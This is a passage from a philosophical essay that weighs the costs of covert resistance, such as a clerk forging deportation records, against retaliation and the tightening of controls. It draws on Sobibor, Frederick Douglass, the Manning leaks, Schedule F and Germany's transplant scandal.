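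The revolts probably affected when the 42,000 died more than whether they did. Himmler had already written in October 1942 that the Jewish workers he was temporarily sparing would one day have to disappear as well. Comparing the 42,000 dead with the 300 who escaped from Sobibor is the wrong way to judge whether the revolts were a catastrophe for the people they were supposed to help, because it assumes that the 42,000 would otherwise have lived.

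McMahan explains in *Proportionate Defense* that proportionality compares an act of defense with doing nothing to prevent the harm, and counts only the effects that the act causes, directly or indirectly. If the SS would have killed a prisoner anyway, the revolts may have taken some months of that person's life, but they did not take a full life.

They may also have taken away some people's only chance of survival. Jewish laborers in other parts of occupied Poland stayed alive into 1944, and some survived the war. Purely for illustration, if 5% of the 42,000 killed in the massacre would otherwise have lived to see liberation, that would be about 2,100 people, seven times the number who broke out of Sobibor.

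Even on that assumption, hardly anyone would say that the prisoners at Sobibor should have stayed where they were. The SS was going to kill them, and they could not have known what Himmler would order three weeks later. Dobos's intuition about rebels is strongest in a case like this. It would be much weaker for an outsider in no danger who had good reason to expect the massacre.

For the clerk, the baseline is what the office would have done if the clerk had not altered the files. If the office responds to the forgery by deporting 60 people whom it would have deported within three months anyway, each of them loses up to three months in the country, which is a much smaller harm than deporting 60 people with secure permits. The office might also use the forgery as a pretext for a mass removal it had already planned. The clerk would then have changed the officials' stated reason for the removal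 but not caused it.

It is less clear what "doing nothing" means for the resister. McMahan rejects the proposal to compare a war with whatever the state would most likely have done instead, because a state that would otherwise have committed genocide could then call almost any war proportionate. Similarly, a clerk who would otherwise have worked overtime on deportations can't count giving up the overtime as a benefit of the scheme.

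### How much retaliation the scheme could bear

Let *B* be the number of people who would otherwise have stayed but whom the office would deport in retaliation if it discovered the scheme. Suppose for now that each of these deportations cancels out one rescue. The clerk still saves four people a month and has a 5% monthly risk of discovery.

If the rescues are durable, the calculation is the same every month. The clerk has a 95% chance of saving four more people, which is 3.8 on average, and a 5% chance of setting off the retaliation, which costs 0.05*B* on average. The two are equal when *B* is 76. Over *T* months the expected net number saved is

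(76 − *B*)(1 − 0.95ᵀ)

so the scheme breaks even at 76 however long it runs. Length only magnifies the result. If *B* is 60, the clerk can expect a net gain of about 7 people in one year and 11 in two. If *B* is 100, the clerk can expect a net loss of about 11 in one year and 17 in two.

If discovery also undoes the rescues, the clerk saves 4*T* people by staying hidden for *T* months, and otherwise saves nobody and causes *B* deportations. The scheme breaks even when

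*B* = 4*T* × 0.95ᵀ / (1 − 0.95ᵀ)

which is about 56 for 12 months and 40 for 24. Here a longer scheme can bear less retaliation, because the clerk is more likely to be caught and has more to lose.

The possibility of retaliation also makes it best to stop sooner. With reversible rescues, another month is worth the risk only while the number of people already protected plus the number exposed to retaliation (*B*) is below 76. The clerk reaches that limit after 19 months without retaliation, but after nine if *B* is 40. Every four people exposed to retaliation shorten the scheme by a month, assuming, as before, that the danger ends when the clerk stops.

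The three views of mediated harm differ on how much weight to give each deportation carried out in retaliation. The permissive view sets the weight at zero, and the intermediate view might set it at half. The restrictive view doesn't discount it. If causing harm counts three times as heavily as failing to prevent it, as an earlier example supposed, the undiscounted weight is three, not one.

| Weight of each person deported in retaliation | Break-even *B*, durable rescues | Break-even *B*, reversible rescues, 12 months | Break-even *B*, reversible rescues, 24 months |
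|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit | No limit | No limit |
| ½ | 152 | 113 | 79 |
| 1 | 76 | 56 | 40 |
| 3 | 25 | 19 | 13 |

These limits are so far apart that whether the scheme is permissible could easily depend on how the dispute about mediated harm is resolved. If an office would deport 30 people in retaliation, the scheme is unjustifiable at any length in the table with a weight of three, but well within the limit with a weight of one half.

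Preventing as much harm as the retaliation would cause may not be enough. McMahan holds that harming people who have done nothing to lose their protection requires preventing a substantially greater harm. A clerk who expected 75 deportations in retaliation could hardly justify the scheme to those 75 people by pointing to a tiny expected gain for others.

Retaliation is rarely certain, so *B* should be an average. On the expected-value reading, a 10% chance that the office deports 760 people counts the same as a certainty that it deports 76. The clerk's best evidence is how the office behaved after earlier forgeries. If it only dismissed the forger, *B* may be close to zero, though new rules and monitoring could still harm people. If it once removed everyone from a street, the clerk needs a good reason to expect a milder response this time.

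## How controls tighten after a deception is exposed

An office that discovers a forgery may tighten its controls even if it punishes nobody. It may add checks, monitor more closely or allow less discretion. Unlike retaliation, this requires no malice. A conscientious manager who finds false entries in a public register will want to prevent more of them, whatever their views on deportation.

Suppose the registry lets every clerk correct an entry without a second signature, and also lets clerks send a doubtful file back for review. The clerk's colleagues use the second power lawfully, and the reviews keep six people a month in the country who would otherwise be deported. Then the clerk's scheme comes out:

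1. An auditor compares two copies of a file and finds a changed date, so the office learns that somebody is forging entries and how.
2. The office closes that method, for example by having a computer compare all the copies every night.
3. Because the office can't tell which other clerks might do the same, it withdraws discretion from all of them. A supervisor must now approve every correction and every request for a review.
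4. Anyone who later wants to alter a file runs a higher risk, and the honest colleagues can no longer send files back on their own judgement.

If the nightly comparison raises the monthly risk of discovery from 5% to 15%, a second clerk who tries the same scheme for a year can expect to save about 19 people instead of 35, even if the benefits are durable. The honest colleagues lose more. They were pursuing much the same aim as the clerk without breaking any rule, and their method could have continued indefinitely.

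### The "Upperground Railroad"

The abolitionist Frederick Douglass, who escaped from slavery in Maryland in 1838, described the first two of these steps in *My Bondage and My Freedom* (1855). The Underground Railroad was the secret network that helped fugitives reach the North. Some western abolitionists talked about it so openly that Douglass called it the "Upperground Railroad", with stations "far better known to the slaveholders than to the slaves". Slaveholders could read the newspapers, warn each other and pay for patrols, while most enslaved people had no chance to learn to read. Publishing an escape method therefore helped slaveholders block it more than it helped enslaved people use it.

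One of Douglass's examples was Henry Brown, an enslaved man in Richmond, Virginia. In March 1849 Brown's helpers shut him in a wooden crate and sent it by express to abolitionists in Philadelphia. He arrived alive and took the name Henry Box Brown. According to World History Encyclopedia's *Henry Box Brown*, he re-enacted the escape for antislavery audiences. Douglass thought that if Brown and his friends had not drawn attention to the method, "we might have had a thousand Box Browns per annum". He made the same complaint about William and Ellen Craft, whose plan he said "perished with the first using". They had escaped from Georgia with Ellen disguised as a white planter and William posing as her servant.

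A thousand crates a year was surely too hopeful. Even if each crate had only a 1% chance of discovery, the method would more likely than not have been discovered by the 69th. Keeping quiet about it could have made it last longer, but heavy use would have exposed it eventually.

It is hard to tell whether publicity or repetition led to the arrest of Samuel Smith, a white man in Richmond who helped Brown escape and was caught trying to help others. Random Thoughts on History's *Henry "Box" Brown's Aide Was Caught Helping Other Slaves in Richmond* (2017) quotes a local newspaper of May 11, 1849, which reported Smith's appearance in court the day before. Brown's own publicity seems to have come later. A press notice that the House Divided Project reproduces puts him at an antislavery meeting in Boston, apparently on May 30. His *Narrative*, which Encyclopedia Virginia's *The Narratives of Henry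 Box Brown* describes, contains an engraving of the box and part of a speech from that year's New England convention. Earlier rumors may have put people in Richmond on their guard, but Brown's lectures and book can't have led to the arrest. Smith may simply have repeated a risky method too many times.

Smith also suffered far more than the helpers in the North. According to the House Divided Project's *1849 Henry Box Brown Escape*, Virginia sentenced him to six years in prison, while nobody charged the Philadelphia abolitionists under the federal fugitive slave law. So if telling the story alerted the authorities, the people who could tell it most safely would not be the ones to suffer.

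Douglass published his life story under his own name but left out how he had escaped. In an 1881 magazine essay, he finally revealed that he had traveled by train posing as a sailor, with papers borrowed from a free Black seaman. He explained that while slavery existed, revealing this could have helped masters stop others from escaping the same way, and would have endangered the people who helped him. The public could still learn what slavery was like without learning how he escaped. Brown's story was harder to divide this way, because audiences came to hear about the box.

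### Monitoring after the Manning leaks

In 2010 Chelsea Manning, a US Army intelligence analyst, gave hundreds of thousands of classified documents to WikiLeaks. President Obama responded on October 7, 2011, with Executive Order 13587, published in the Federal Register as *Structural Reforms To Improve the Security of Classified Networks* (2011). According to a White House fact sheet, available from the Office of Justice Programs, the reforms came from a committee the government set up "in the wake of WikiLeaks". Every agency that used classified networks had to name a senior official to oversee the sharing and protection of information, and had to run a program to detect and prevent insider threats. According to FedSmith's *Federal Employees and the Insider Threat to National Security* (2013), the order attracted little attention until articles about it appeared that year.

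Here the government itself linked the new controls to the exposure, and it applied them to a whole class of people, most of whom had never leaked anything. However, the controls did not take away everyone's access. The order's title also mentions the "responsible sharing" of classified information, and the order was evidently meant to let analysts in different agencies keep exchanging it. Authorities often need the discretion that resisters abuse, which limits how much of it they will withdraw.

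The new programs didn't stop Edward Snowden from copying National Security Agency files less than two years later. Later leakers presumably had a lower chance of success than Manning, but they still had some chance.

Leakers also can't expect to avoid this kind of reaction, because a successful leak is public. They can treat tighter controls as nearly certain and ask whether one disclosure is worth it. Controls on the clerk tighten only if the scheme fails, so the clerk is much more likely to leave them out when deciding whether to act.

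### Job protections in the US civil service

In September 2018 the *New York Times* published an anonymous article by a senior official in the first Trump administration, who claimed to belong to a "resistance" that was frustrating parts of the president's agenda from within. On October 21, 2020, President Trump signed Executive Order 13957, which created a category of government jobs called Schedule F. Agencies could move career staff with policy roles into it and then dismiss them without the usual procedures and appeals. President Biden revoked the order in January 2021. Trump restored it in January 2025 under the name Schedule Policy/Career.

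The article's connection to the 2020 order is weak, although the sequence looks like boasting followed by punishment. A week after the order, Miles Taylor, a former official at the Department of Homeland Security, revealed that he had written the article. He had been a political appointee, whom the president could already dismiss at will, so Schedule F would not have affected him. If the article did contribute to the order, other people suffered the consequences.

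The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which manages the federal workforce, has since made a broader case that career staff resist, in *Improving Performance, Accountability and Responsiveness in the Civil Service* (2026), a rule that took effect on March 9, 2026. The section on resistance doesn't cite the 2018 article. Its evidence includes news reports of "malicious compliance", an email praising the "brave resistance" of staff at the National Labor Relations Board, and research on environmental enforcement under President Reagan. The Department of Education told OPM that career employees had not helped constructively with important regulations during Trump's first term. OPM also complained that somebody had leaked a draft of the rule to the press on the day it briefed the agencies.

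OPM concludes that resistance is widespread and more often covert than open. It accepts that most federal employees do their jobs faithfully and describes the others as a "significant minority", but gives no figure. Its rule is meant partly to address secret sabotage, yet some of the examples it uses to support the rule involve open resistance. An administrative judge at the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission emailed the whole agency to say that she would not help carry out what she called illegal orders. Staff at the US African Development Foundation refused to let a government cost-cutting team into their building.

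OPM received 40,500 comments, 94% of which opposed the proposal, and many challenged this evidence. One commenter objected that OPM had not identified a single case in which managers confronted resistance and could not deal with it under the existing rules. OPM replied that the existing rules must be inadequate because resistance is so common. This doesn't quite answer the objection. Managers may fail to stop covert resistance because they don't know who is doing it, and a faster way to dismiss people won't help them find out. It might still deter some resisters, but it would frighten honest employees too.

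*Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service*, the White House order that moved the first employees into that schedule on June 3, 2026, gives misconduct and poor performance as reasons and doesn't mention resistance. It reports that barely two-fifths of federal supervisors believe they could remove someone for serious misconduct. But Bloomberg Government's *Trump Tightens Grip on Federal Workers Even in Scaled-Back Form* reports that at the signing, White House adviser James Sherk complained of employees "trying to undermine the wishes of the American people".

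Opponents give a different account of the motive. The Government Accountability Project, a whistleblower organization, and a federal employees' association argue in their *Amended Complaint*, filed June 24, 2026, that a central purpose of the new schedule is to replace career staff with political loyalists. They quote J.D. Vance, who said before becoming vice president that he would advise Trump to fire "every single midlevel bureaucrat". OPM denies this purpose and points out that its rule forbids loyalty tests. The plaintiffs have an interest in their account, but remarks like Vance's are evidence that some officials wanted these powers regardless of any resistance. On that view, resisters supplied a justification for the change but did not cause it.

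Bednar (2026), in *Inside the Implementation of Schedule Policy/Career*, reports that the June order moved about 8,000 employees, compared with an original estimate of 50,000. Nearly all the positions are senior, but they include lawyers, personnel staff and epidemiologists as well as managers. Bednar suspects that the administration kept the list short to help its case in court and will add to it later. Several lawsuits were pending in June 2026.

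Employees who use lawful channels may also lose some protection. OPM says that the employing agencies will now enforce the ban on retaliating against whistleblowers in these positions, instead of the independent Office of Special Counsel. AIP reports that the largest federal employees' union fears for workers who once felt comfortable reporting waste and fraud. An employee who discovers wrongdoing could have less reason to report it openly, and perhaps more reason to obstruct it in secret.

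### Germany's transplant scandal

In the summer of 2012, it emerged that a surgeon at the university hospital in Göttingen had supplied false information about patients who needed livers. The false information made them look sicker, which moved them up the waiting list. Investigators later found manipulation at other German hospitals.

Prosecutors said the surgeon had falsified the records out of ambition and for transplant bonuses, while he maintained that he had wanted to help his patients. A court in Göttingen acquitted him in 2015, and the Federal Court of Justice upheld the acquittal in 2017. If he was telling the truth, he resembles the registry clerk, since he falsified records to save particular people from a set of rules. But there were too few livers, so each one that went to a favored patient was unavailable to someone else, just as an office with a deportation quota replaces each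 person spared with another.

Organ donation in Germany fell before there was a verdict on his motives. The country had 1,200 deceased donors in 2011, 1,046 in 2012 and 876 in 2013, a fall of 27% in two years. Donation depends on trust, because families often have to decide whether to consent and hospital staff have to report possible donors. Many people may have become less willing to take part in a system that doctors had cheated. No authority imposed this loss of cooperation as a punishment.

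The scandal can't explain the whole decline, however. The number of donors had already fallen by about 7% in 2011, from 1,296. If it had kept falling at that rate, there would have been about 1,030 donors in 2013, roughly 150 more than there were. German donors provide about three organs each on average, so by this crude estimate the scandal led to the loss of around 450 organs in 2013 alone. Even this may overstate the scandal's effect. Between 2010 and 2015 the number of possible donors in German hospitals rose, but hospitals reported a smaller share of them. Staff might have reported a smaller share because they were overworked, even without a scandal.

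Some of the new controls were clearly improvements. In 2013 the German parliament made it a crime to falsify a patient's data for the waiting list. Doctors from several disciplines now had to decide together whom to list, and inspectors checked the transplant programs. A surgeon who wanted to cheat for a patient lost the chance, but patients whose doctors had reported honestly were less likely to lose a liver to someone else's false figures. Tighter controls set back the clerk's aim only because the registry serves an unjust policy.

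### Whether the controls would have come anyway

A resister can fairly object that authorities tighten controls all the time. The registry might have bought the comparison software next year anyway, in which case discovery would only have brought the purchase forward. If the office had already planned to end clerks' discretion in six months, the forgery could deprive colleagues of at most six months of lawful reviews, affecting at most 36 people.

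Dates are the easiest evidence to check. A budget request for the software from before the discovery would be evidence that the clerk's forgery didn't prompt the new controls, while a memo proposing it the following week would be evidence that it did. It also helps to check whether the controls address the deception. A nightly comparison of copies fits the clerk's forgery closely, but a new power to dismiss every clerk at will doesn't, which suggests that somebody wanted that power for another reason. The insider threat programs fit the leaks that came before them much better than Schedule F fits an article by a political appointee.

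The best evidence would come from comparing similar offices. If twenty registries kept the same kinds of records and only five discovered forgeries, researchers could see whether those five withdrew more discretion over the next two years than the other fifteen. They would also have to check whether the five were already stricter, since strict offices find more forgeries. For the transplant scandal, researchers could compare donation in Germany with donation in neighboring countries that shared its system for allocating organs. Nobody can make such a comparison for a single presidential order.

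Exposure can also bring reform. Brown's lectures may have done more against slavery than any number of further escapes by crate. If the clerk's arrest led reporters to ask why an official would risk prison over these files, the ministry might suspend the deportations. At 200 deportations a month, even a 5% chance of a one-year suspension would spare 120 people on average, more than the 72 whom the colleagues could not help during a year without discretion.

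The clerk shouldn't rely on this. The ministry would probably present the case as a forgery scandal, and a secret scheme is a poor way to persuade anyone that the records were unjust. If there really is a 5% chance of reform, the clerk could seek it by giving the facts to a newspaper, without forging anything, so the prospect of reform would be a reason to speak out rather than alter files.

### What the colleagues' discretion is worth

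The office may restore the clerks' discretion after a while, so the loss depends on how long the restrictions last. Suppose they last 12 months, during which the colleagues would have lawfully spared 72 people. The chance of discovery within the first year is 46%, so the expected loss is about 33 people. The scheme's expected gain over the same year is about 35 if the benefits are durable. If the restrictions last 13 months, the expected loss slightly exceeds the gain.

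| Months without discretion | People colleagues can't spare | Expected loss from a one-year scheme | Expected gain minus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 36 | 17 | +18 |
| 12 | 72 | 33 | +2 |
| 13 | 78 | 36 | −1 |
| 24 | 144 | 66 | −31 |
| 36 | 216 | 99 | −64 |

If the benefits are durable, the break-even point is just under 13 months, the time the colleagues need to spare 76 people. As with retaliation, this does not depend on how long the scheme runs. If the benefits are reversible, the break-even point is about nine months for a one-year scheme and between six and seven months for a two-year one.

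These figures count a person the colleagues can no longer help the same as a person the clerk rescues. The clerk might argue that the people the colleagues can no longer help should count for less, because the office chose the new rules. That argument is weaker here than it is for reprisals, since almost any manager, even a fair one, would respond to forged records with more checks. But the clerk doesn't deport the people the colleagues can no longer protect, and may be less responsible for what happens to them than if a false entry had put their names on the list.

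It is hard to predict how long restrictions will last. Schedule F ended after three months, when the presidency changed hands, and came back four years later. A requirement for a second signature on a form can remain after everyone who remembers the reason for it has left. If the clerk thinks six months and three years are equally likely, the average is 21 months, well beyond the break-even point.

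The figures also bear on whether the clerk has a less harmful alternative. With 12 months of restrictions, the scheme's net gain is only about two people in a year. If the clerk could lawfully send back enough doubtful files to spare one more person every quarter, that would save four people a year without forgery or anything for an auditor to find. A clerk who has never tried the lawful method can't know that forgery works better.

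### When several clerks act alone

If ten clerks in the same registry are secretly altering files without knowing about one another, each will estimate the risk from his or her own alterations and still see a 54% chance of lasting a year. But once an auditor finds any one of the forgeries, the office will withdraw discretion from everybody. The chance that all ten get through a month undetected is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, and the chance that they all get through a year is about 0.2%.

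If each clerk saves four people a month until the first discovery ends all the schemes, the ten clerks can expect to save about 60 people in total, while one clerk acting alone could expect to save 76. Nine clerks would save about 61, so the tenth slightly lowers the total, even though that clerk personally saves about six people and can reasonably believe they are helping.

The colleagues who act lawfully lose more than this. A lone clerk completes 19 months on average before discovery, while ten clerks complete about one and a half. If the office never restored discretion, the colleagues would lose it about 17 or 18 months sooner with ten clerks than with one, a loss of some 105 people. Someone who examined only one clerk's scheme would miss this loss.

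Economists know this pattern from shared fisheries, where each boat gains from its own catch but all of them suffer when the stock collapses. Fishing crews can at least see each other and agree on limits, but the ten clerks can't, because asking a colleague whether he or she also forges files would be dangerous. Being numerous protected Scott's peasants partly because the state couldn't easily take away their control over their own harvests, whereas the office can change everyone's powers in the registry in an afternoon.

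A clerk can't find out how many colleagues are also forging, but the reasons that persuaded this clerk would probably persuade some others with the same access and conscience. Even one other forger nearly doubles the monthly risk. The clerk could also choose a method that doesn't depend on a power the colleagues need. Secretly warning people before their removal dates might save fewer, but an office that discovered the warnings would have less reason to stop honest clerks from sending files back for review.
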